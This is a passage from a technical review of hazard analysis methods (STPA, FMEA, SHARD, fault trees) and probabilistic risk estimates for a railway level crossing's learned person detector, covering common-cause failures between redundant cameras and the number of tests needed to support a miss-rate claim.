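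The 19 requirements could be valuable to aviation however they were found, but it is less clear that the team found them because it used STPA. A new team analysing a system that another team has already analysed will probably find something new with any method. To separate the effect of STPA from that of a second look, the researchers would have needed another new team to draw fault trees from scratch. Neither Sulaman and colleagues nor Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the STPA analysts in these comparisons worked without seeing the earlier results.

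The spacecraft result also conflicts with the car result. The spacecraft team reported that STPA found everything the older methods had found, but 8 of the 21 entries in Beer's FMEA of the car had no match in the STPA. The difference may come from the systems, the analysts' experience or who did the matching. People who have developed a method might more readily decide that one of its broad entries covers a specific failure.

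This problem extends beyond STPA's developers. Qi and colleagues scored their own extension, DeepSTPA, against ordinary STPA, and much of the defence of fault trees comes from people who teach them.

### Asking people which method they would use

Some comparisons are about whether a method suits the people who would use it. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, considered the four methods for automatic emergency braking in cars. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, is used to find ways that ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident. Sun and colleagues evaluated the methods with a technology acceptance model, which treats adoption of a new tool as depending on factors such as how useful people expect it to be and how much effort they expect it to take. They also discussed combining the methods.

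This approach can help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but engineers can like a method that misses hazards. The Electric Power Research Institute's comparison for nuclear plants found that no single method was sufficient. That result also leaves open how many hazards each method found and whether the analysts already knew what to look for.

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners from six companies, all of whom assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of learned systems. Only two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed each with the participant for about ten minutes.

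The practitioners thought both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. Several noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model, and suggested pairing it with knowledge of where the model would be used. They liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and losses. Some doubted that control loops could represent social relationships accurately.

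They also had trouble applying the methods to the model itself. One researcher said that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries, so they are hard to list for an FMEA. Others said it was hard to draw a control structure for a model. This fits the earlier finding that both methods work better on the decisions around a detector than on its layers.

None of the practitioners had expertise in safety engineering, and they gave first impressions of methods that take days to learn. They were also thinking mainly about unfairness and other social harms. The interviews are therefore poor evidence about which method would find more hazards at a level crossing, but better evidence about what might stop a company from using either method.

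### A robot that supports patients

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* offers more recent evidence from a system that senses people and acts on them. The robot, MammoBot, has two arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray, because staff can't stay beside the patient during the exposure. It uses thermal sensors to estimate the patient's posture and force sensors to help control how hard the arms press.

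The developers used both STPA and SHARD, a method related to HAZOP for finding services that are missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They worked with radiographers, lawyers, computer scientists and roboticists. They applied SHARD to technical and procedural problems, and used STPA only for mistakes by the radiographer and the patient.

The analyses led them to tighten all 19 of the original requirements and add 8 more. Counting the method that they credit for each change gives this result:

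| Credited method | Requirements tightened | Requirements added |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 10 | 3 |
| STPA only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

The developers chose not to repeat SHARD's technical faults in the STPA, so the counts largely reflect how they divided the work and are not evidence that SHARD is nearly twice as productive. They believe either method alone would probably have missed hazards, but they did not test this by having separate teams analyse the whole robot.

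The overlap between the methods' findings may be more informative than the differences. The developers found with SHARD that an X-ray could start before anyone had confirmed that the patient was still, and with STPA that the radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking the patient's posture. Both findings support the same new requirement, which locks the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are still, and the patient and radiographer have both agreed. An analyst can find this hazard by asking what happens if a step comes early, whether a machine or a person performs it.

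The paper credits STPA with a requirement that the system show when an automatic decision, such as posture detection, is still provisional. That would also help a dispatcher judge an alert. But the paper is limited as evidence about learned detection. Although it calls the robot embodied AI, it describes no trained model in the sensing module, and it analyzes a planned workflow for a prototype that no clinic has used.

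### Estimating what both methods missed

None of these researchers had a complete list of hazards, so they could compare the methods with each other but could not measure what share of the hazards each method found.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the lake's population.

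The same calculation works on the car system's merged list of 30 entries. The FMEA accounts for 19 of them, of which 11 were also in the STPA. If the FMEA entries were a fair sample of everything that could be found, the STPA found 11/19, or 58%, of the total. The total would then be:

22 × 19 / 11 = 38

On this estimate, both analysts missed the same 8 entries. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the two searches were independent and that every entry is equally easy to find, when some are unlikely to be found by either analyst. The estimate also does not show that both analysts overlooked human error entirely, because neither list contains an example of it.

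Researchers could partly check each method's findings against records of real accidents, but near misses often go unrecorded, and an analyst may know about a famous accident before starting.

### Is it the method or the analyst?

Only one person used each method on the car system. Beer, who did the FMEA, had decades of industrial experience, while Sulaman, who did the STPA, was a doctoral student with at most five years of experience, according to the paper. If they had swapped methods, the results might have been quite different.

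Sulaman and colleagues cite earlier work warning that two analysts who start with the same information will very probably get different results. They see little or no chance that this affected their comparison, because both analysts were experienced and worked independently. This is hard to accept, since working independently stops analysts from copying each other but doesn't make them equally good.

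To know how much the method matters, researchers also need to know how closely two people using the same method agree. The two analyses of the car system shared 11 of 30 entries, or 37%. The method explains much of the difference only if two people using STPA on the same system would share far more than that, such as 80%.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment can't provide this figure either. Three groups used STPA, but each analysed a different system, so no two STPA reports are directly comparable. A railway should be cautious about relying on one analysis by one team until someone has measured this. A second team using the same method may add more than the same team using a second method, or it may add less.

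### What the methods cost

The evidence on effort is mixed. Sulaman and colleagues estimated afterwards, without precise measurements, that the FMEA and the STPA had taken about the same time. The students took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA, but they were beginners working against a time limit. The researchers who analysed the altitude-change procedure argued that STPA should take less effort in large systems. An FMEA analyst starts by listing every failure, including harmless ones, while an STPA analyst can stop breaking down a cause once there is an effective way to prevent it.

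That argument is plausible for a system with thousands of parts and only a few hazards, but less convincing for the level crossing, which has few parts and involves many human decisions. An STPA can grow quickly when it includes operators and organisations, as it did for Elizebeth and colleagues, who identified 317 unsafe control actions.

Filling in tables may also take only a small part of the total time. The MammoBot team needed workshops to establish how the clinic worked before they could start analyzing hazards. Rismani and colleagues' interviewees worried about the cost of bringing in outside experts and explaining the project to them. They also said companies reward product teams for launching products, so a team has little reason to spend weeks on an analysis that might delay a launch.

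FMEA has an advantage here because many interviewees had already used something like it. They expected STPA to require more training and more cooperation between teams, and wanted concrete evidence of its benefits before making that effort. Existing comparisons provide little of that evidence for a company developing a learned detector.

### An experiment on a learned detection chain

A more decisive experiment would need a system with hazards known to the organisers but not the analysts. The organisers could build a working replica of the level crossing, with a real learned detector, simulated trains and trained dispatchers, and put 40 hazards into it. These might include a camera feed that can freeze, training labels that leave out wheelchair users, an alert that disappears behind a van, and a threshold change that nobody mentions to the dispatchers. The organisers would run each hazard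 to confirm that it can lead to a simulated death.

Specialists in fault trees and FMEA should devise half of these hazards, and STPA specialists the other half. Otherwise, the list could unintentionally favour one method, as Leveson's categories may have done in the student experiment.

The organisers would then randomly assign experienced analysts to teams of four, with the same documents, access to the same dispatchers and engineers, and 40 hours each. The teams would work under four conditions:

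| Method | Extra material |
|---|---|
| Fault trees and FMEA | None |
| Fault trees and FMEA | A finished control structure diagram |
| STPA | None |
| Whatever the team likes | None |

The second condition addresses the main dispute about component analysis. Suppose the STPA teams find more hazards involving dispatchers and managers than the teams in the first condition. If the teams with the diagram do just as well as the STPA teams, component methods can find these hazards when the analyst has a diagram that includes the right people. If the STPA teams still do better, STPA's questions about each command probably help too. The fourth condition shows whether any of the methods is better than sensible people thinking for a week without a method. A railway interested in combined procedures could add a fifth condition.

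Editors would rewrite every finding as a plain account of what goes wrong and when, without terms like "failure mode" or "unsafe control action". Judges who didn't know which method had produced a finding would decide whether it matched a known hazard. They should require enough detail to act on, so "the dispatcher may not respond" would not count as finding the unannounced threshold change. Teams would probably also find real hazards that the organisers had not planned. The judges could test these in the replica and add them to the list.

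The main result would be the share of hazards each team found, reported separately for equipment, the detector, the dispatcher and the organisation. The organisers should also count false leads and measure how much teams using the same method agree. They should test each team's proposed requirements in the replica as well, because a team could correctly identify the van problem but propose a louder alarm, which would not make anyone safer.

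The number of teams depends on how large a difference the experiment has to detect. Suppose the standard deviation among teams using the same method is about 10 percentage points (an invented figure). To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 17 teams per condition. For a 20-point difference, it would need about 6. With four conditions, the larger experiment would take 68 teams and 10,880 hours of analysts' time, and the smaller one 24 teams and 3,840 hours. The smaller experiment is expensive but feasible for an industry body, and it could detect a difference big enough to justify changing a standard.

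The replica would still contain mostly hazards that somebody had imagined. To cover hazards that nobody had imagined, a railway could have several teams analyse a real crossing before its detection system goes live, and seal their reports. After a few years, independent judges would compare the reports with what had happened. The railway would have to record near misses independently of the detector, for example by having people review a random sample of the video, because otherwise the results would leave out the events the detector missed.

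## Can the risk of a learned detection chain be given a probability?

After a railway has listed the hazards at its level crossing, it still has to decide which to fix first and whether it can accept the rest. Probabilities would help with both decisions, provided they are roughly right.

### The case for numbers and the case against

Regulators often express safety limits as probabilities. US launch authorities, for example, require the expected probability of a casualty on each flight to be below a threshold (Rising and Leveson, 2018, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. At that limit, one train running day and night would have a dangerous miss about once every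 1,100 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such trains would have nearly one a year.

The best argument for numbers is that without them a company cannot show that it has met such a limit or tell which improvement would save the most lives for the money. For their thesis *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, which Leveson supervised, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) interviewed 23 people who deal with risk in US defence projects. Some managers valued the risk matrix, a grid of severity against probability, because everyone understands it and it draws senior people's attention to the highest risks.

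STPA leaves likelihood out because its developers think analysts usually can't know it. Rising and Leveson argue that software does not fail at random and that nobody can know a hazard's likelihood before the detailed design exists, or at any point if the system depends heavily on software. They add that analysts who estimate it anyway often wrongly dismiss hazards early in a project as marginal or extremely unlikely. Gregorian and Yoo also object that people overlook unquantifiable hazards until an accident happens. At the crossing, the safety report would include the tracker's figure but might barely mention the unannounced threshold change.

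Boeing's failure estimate for the 787's lithium-ion battery shows how wrong such a number can be. Boeing predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures, but two batteries caught fire within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

The battery also shows an advantage of numerical risk estimates, because two fires were enough to prove Boeing's estimate wrong. If Boeing had only rated the risk "low", it could have kept that rating after the fires.

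The railway can estimate how often the crossing's learned detector misses people, as long as it tests with people and conditions like those at the crossing. The claim that likelihood is unknowable for software is therefore too strong for such a detector. The detector will usually give the same answer each time it processes the same image, so it doesn't fail at random in the way a bulb burns out. The uncertainty comes from not knowing who will step onto the track, in what light and in what posture.

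### Where the tracker's 0.01 comes from

The 0.01 for "track not confirmed" in the crossing's fault tree assumes that the detector misses a person in 10% of frames, at random. Under the 3-in-5 rule, the tracker fails if it gets 0, 1 or 2 detections:

0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.0086

Real misses may instead come from a pose or a light condition that lasts for all five frames. If 1 person in 10 kneels, and the detector never finds kneeling people and always finds everyone else, it still misses people in 10% of frames. The tracker now fails for every kneeling person, so the probability is 0.1, nearly twelve times higher. This table shows four detectors with the same miss rate per frame:

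| How the misses occur | Probability that the track is not confirmed |
|---|---|
| At random in every frame | 0.0086 |
| Half from people the detector never finds, half at random | 0.051 |
| All from people the detector never finds | 0.1 |
| All from 1 person in 6, whom the detector finds in only 2 of every 5 frames | 0.167 |

The last detector does worst because its misses are spread out just enough to defeat the tracking rule for as many people as possible.

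A supplier's miss rate per frame is therefore not enough for the railway's fault tree. The railway should count people instead of frames, and record whether the tracker confirmed each person in time. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, face the same problem with test drives, where consecutive frames look alike. They assume that frames are probably still closely related when a car has moved less than a metre, and mostly unrelated after 10 metres. The crossing's camera never moves, so its frames may stay related for as long as the person and the light stay the same.

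### A second camera and the beta-factor model

Suppose the railway adds a thermal camera with its own detector and tracker, and the system raises an alert if either tracker confirms a person. Each tracker fails to confirm 1 person in 100. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail to confirm the same person is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Engineers use the beta-factor model when they suspect that one cause could defeat both channels. They divide each channel's failures into two groups. A share β comes from common causes, which defeat both channels at once, and the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

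P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, β is 0.1 and the probability that both cameras miss is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108. This is almost eleven times the probability for independent cameras, and nearly all of it comes from common-cause misses.

A third sensor would add little if the common causes defeated it too, because the probability that all three fail would be 0.001 + 0.009³, which is still about 0.001. The railway would do better to look for what the sensors have in common.

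The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always makes every channel fail and that all channels are equally likely to fail. It still gives a more cautious estimate than multiplying the channels' failure probabilities, which amounts to setting β to zero.

The two kinds of dependence, between frames and between cameras, can decide whether the railway meets its target of at most 1 missed stop order in 100. This table keeps the fault tree's other figures, including the automatic backup:

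| Misses by one camera | Misses by the two cameras | Both fail | No stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in each frame (0.01) | Independent | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| Random in each frame (0.01) | A tenth in common | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| Last as long as the person is there (0.1) | Independent | 0.01 | 0.0112 |
| Last as long as the person is there (0.1) | A tenth in common | 0.0181 | 0.0193 |

Each camera misses people in 10% of frames in all four rows, but the final result varies by a factor of 15. The railway meets its target in the first two rows but not in the last two.

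### How often detectors miss the same things

The crossing's two cameras could easily fail for the same reason. Suppose the model team labels the thermal images by copying the boxes from colour images taken at the same moment. If the colour labels leave out people in wheelchairs, so do the thermal ones, and both detectors learn to ignore wheelchair users. Neither camera will then raise an alert for a wheelchair user, even though the two have different optics, networks and power supplies. Two suppliers that buy training data from the same source could create the same problem without knowing it.

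*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists other ways several sensors can go wrong together. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system merges it, and bad conditions outside can combine with wear inside a sensor. The resulting errors can look like normal variation in the scene, so a monitor designed for single faults may miss them. At the crossing, one overloaded network switch could delay both pictures.

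In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on the same driving scenes (LiDAR measures distance with laser light). They recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the LiDAR detector missed 15.6%. Both detectors missed the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses had been independent.

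That difference looks modest only because both detectors miss so much. Fitting the beta-factor formula to these figures gives a common share of roughly a fifth. If two detectors that each missed 1 person in 100 had the same share, their joint miss rate would be about 20 times what it would be if their misses were independent. Nobody knows whether the share would stay the same as detectors improve. Cao and colleagues also counted misses in single frames, did not test thermal cameras, and could not examine the effects of weather and light.

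Using different detectors on the same camera helps most when their designs differ. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared combinations of detectors in a driving simulator. They counted an object as covered if at least one detector got it right. These figures are the shares that every detector in the combination got wrong, including false detections as well as misses:

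| Combination | Wrong in every detector |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n with a close relative, YOLOv5n | 15.6% |
| YOLOv8n on two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% |
| YOLOv8n with FCOS, a different design | 7.8% |
| Five detectors of different designs | 4.4% |

If the errors had been independent, roughly 4% would have remained for the two YOLO detectors and 3% for YOLOv8n with FCOS. A second camera running the same detector was hardly better than a second detector of the same family, so a railway that bought two copies of its existing system would gain little.

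The percentages are also a best case, because they hold only if the system always picks the right answer when its detectors disagree. If the system sent an alert whenever either detector found a person, it would keep all the correct detections but also all the false ones, and more false alerts could make the dispatcher less likely to respond.

Separate training does not guarantee independence either. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to classify small pictures, such as handwritten characters, and varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. For two detectors that each miss 1 person in 100, a correlation of 0.6 would mean a joint miss rate of:

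0.01² + 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.006

This is 60 times the figure for independent networks. Networks given views of an object from different sides did better, though still not as well as independent ones. Training could also force the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then got worse.

The 0.6 came from easy tasks with toy data, so it is not an estimate for the crossing. No theory yet gives a better one. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) limits its conclusions to the models and datasets it tested and leaves mathematical bounds on the correlation to later work. To get an estimate, the railway would have to measure how often its own two detectors miss the same people.

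### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the railway wants to show that the system misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. It tests the system n times and sees no misses. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%, which gives:

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

To reach a limit of 0.001, the railway therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. For a joint miss rate of 0.0001, which was calculated by assuming the cameras were independent, it would need about 30,000 trials without a miss.

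The trials have to be independent, so 3,000 frames of one person don't count as 3,000 trials, and neither do 3,000 crossings by one actor in the same coat. In the earlier example, with 10 people on the track for every 10,000 trains, the railway would need to run 3 million trains to observe 3,000 people. It would have to stage most of the trials, using a varied group of people and no trains.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If all 3,000 people walk across on clear days, the railway has learned almost nothing about fog or wheelchairs. To make the same claim for each combination of four kinds of weather and two kinds of light, it would need eight sets of 3,000 trials, or 24,000 in total. Dario and colleagues distinguish two ways that images can later diverge from the training data. The appearance of the scene can change, for example with a new camera, or its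 content can change, for example when people start using a type of mobility scooter that did not exist during the tests. Either change can also make the test results out of date, and a retrained detector needs new trials too.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct evidence that a whole car's perception is safer than a human's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

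If two cameras are independent, the railway can support a joint miss rate of 0.0001 by showing that each one misses fewer than 1 person in 100. At the slightly stricter confidence level that two separate claims require, this takes about 370 trials without a miss per camera, or 740 altogether instead of 30,000. But testing the cameras separately provides no evidence that they are independent. If the railway tested both cameras together on 3,000 people and found no joint misses, it could support a joint rate below 0.001, which is close to what the beta-factor model gave with a tenth of misses in common. That is probably the strongest claim the railway could feasibly prove.

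### A full assessment for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher and colleagues completed the calculation for freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The dangerous event is that the detection system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle.

Each module in their design has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The system has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report that the track is clear. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

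The calculation itself is short:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. This is an assumed value, chosen because published results suggest that current methods do no better than about 2%.
2. Both channels of a module miss with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
4. The train meets an obstacle, or its cameras receive degraded images, twice a day. The rate of dangerous misses is therefore 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

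The result is about 300 times lower than the limit of 10⁻⁷. A single module would far exceed that limit. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but its formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final result.

Justifying the multiplication takes most of the work. The team would first sort images into groups that the network treats alike, to look for kinds of obstacle that it always misses. They would then draw random test images until every group had come up, and repeat this until any undiscovered group of missed obstacles would very probably have appeared. This method can find only kinds of obstacle that are in the image collection. If the collection had no kneeling people, the team would not discover that the network misses them.

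To check that two channels are independent, the team would identify the pixels each channel relied on for its decision and apply a chi-squared test, a standard test for a relationship between two variables. If the test found a relationship, the team would retrain the network or change its design. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that channels that pass this test also miss obstacles independently.

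That conclusion doesn't follow, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a man in dark clothes against dark ballast, who is hard to see by any method. A test may also find no relationship because it used too few images. Counting the obstacles that both channels missed would give more direct evidence.

Weather is the common cause of failure that the design cannot remove. The assessment assumes that at least one channel detects when its camera view is obscured, because dense fog produces a series of identical, shapeless images and heavy snow looks like random noise. After detection, the train stops. Lighter fog could be more dangerous, since it might hide a person but leave enough shapes in the image for it to look normal.

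In the beta-factor model, the system's risk depends heavily on whether the modules' misses are independent. If about 1 in 1,300 of one module's misses were common to all three modules, those misses alone would reach the limit. If the share were a tenth, as in the crossing example, the system would exceed the limit by a factor of more than 130. Given the correlations researchers have measured between detectors, a share as low as 1 in 1,300 seems very unlikely without strong evidence for it.

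Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment depends on assumptions, and they keep the channels' miss rates as variables so that others can insert better values. They note that under the existing railway standard, redundancy counts only as a defence against random hardware faults, so they would rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. The assessment is useful for finding out what a railway would have to prove, but it is not good evidence that such a train would be safe. It also covers only missed obstacles and leaves out unnecessary stops, which six channels that can each make a train brake could cause in large numbers.

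### Ranking STPA results

Teams that use STPA also have to choose what to work on first, and several researchers have proposed methods for this. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail the ranking that Elizebeth and colleagues used for electric aircraft.

In workshops, the regulator, an air traffic service and two companies ranked twenty degrees of loss, from 20 for the death of everyone involved to 1 for a slightly disrupted mission. Each unsafe control action first gets the score of the worst loss it could cause. The controller's position and the experts' scores are considered afterward.

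The method has the same weakness as FMEA's risk priority number: it treats ranks as quantities. The death of everyone scores 20, only a ninth more than serious injuries, which score 18. The complete loss of customers' confidence scores 16, well above the 10 for minor injuries. The workshop participants may have ranked the outcomes correctly, but the gaps between the scores mean very little.

El Badaoui and colleagues try to reduce subjectivity with a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the results many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show whether small disagreements between experts would change the ranking, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share, such as assuming that dispatchers always read their messages.

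El Badaoui and colleagues also review earlier attempts. One applied the risk priority number directly to unsafe control actions, and another used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. This kind of network could represent the crossing's threshold change well, because it can link the threshold to the dispatcher's response. But the analyst would need a probability for every link, and El Badaoui and colleagues object that these probabilities would again depend on uncertain data and expert judgment.

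Gregorian and Yoo replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls, using a scale based on one that Leveson suggested. Here it is with examples from the crossing, strongest first:

| Strength of the control | Example |
|---|---|
| The design removes the cause | A footbridge replaces the crossing |
| The design makes the cause rarer or limits it | An alert stays active when the tracker loses the person |
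| The system or its operators detect the problem and respond | The system sends a stop order if the dispatcher does not respond |
| Only training and procedures | The dispatcher must check the picture before withdrawing a stop order |

An analyst can judge this from a design before it is built, when no failure data exist. The scale also discourages the railway from relying on instructions to the dispatcher.

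However, the strength of a control does not measure how often people need it. A problem that arises every week could rank below one that arises once in a century if the railway has an automatic response to the weekly problem and only a training course for the rare one. A control can also look stronger than it is. The automatic stop order, for example, does not protect a person whom the detector misses.

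Changing the scale won't help a team that doesn't take risk assessment seriously. Gregorian and Yoo's interviewees described risk reviews as a formality, with presentations designed to "make the boss happy". Organisations working on the same project also used different definitions of "low probability". The thesis addresses the inconsistent definitions but not the habit of treating reviews as a formality.

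A railway can sometimes avoid estimating a probability by working out how large it would have to be to matter. Suppose tests support the second row of the table for two cameras, where no stop order goes out on 0.0023 of the occasions that matter. The target is 0.01, which leaves 0.0077 for everything outside the fault tree. If dispatchers wrongly withdrew a stop order on more than 1 in 130 occasions, that alone would exceed the margin. The railway does not know the real rate, but it could test dispatchers in a simulator with the person hidden behind a van. About 390 varied trials without a wrongful withdrawal would support a rate below 1 in 130. If several dispatchers tell the driver to proceed in the first 20 trials, the railway can end the trials early and fix the screen.
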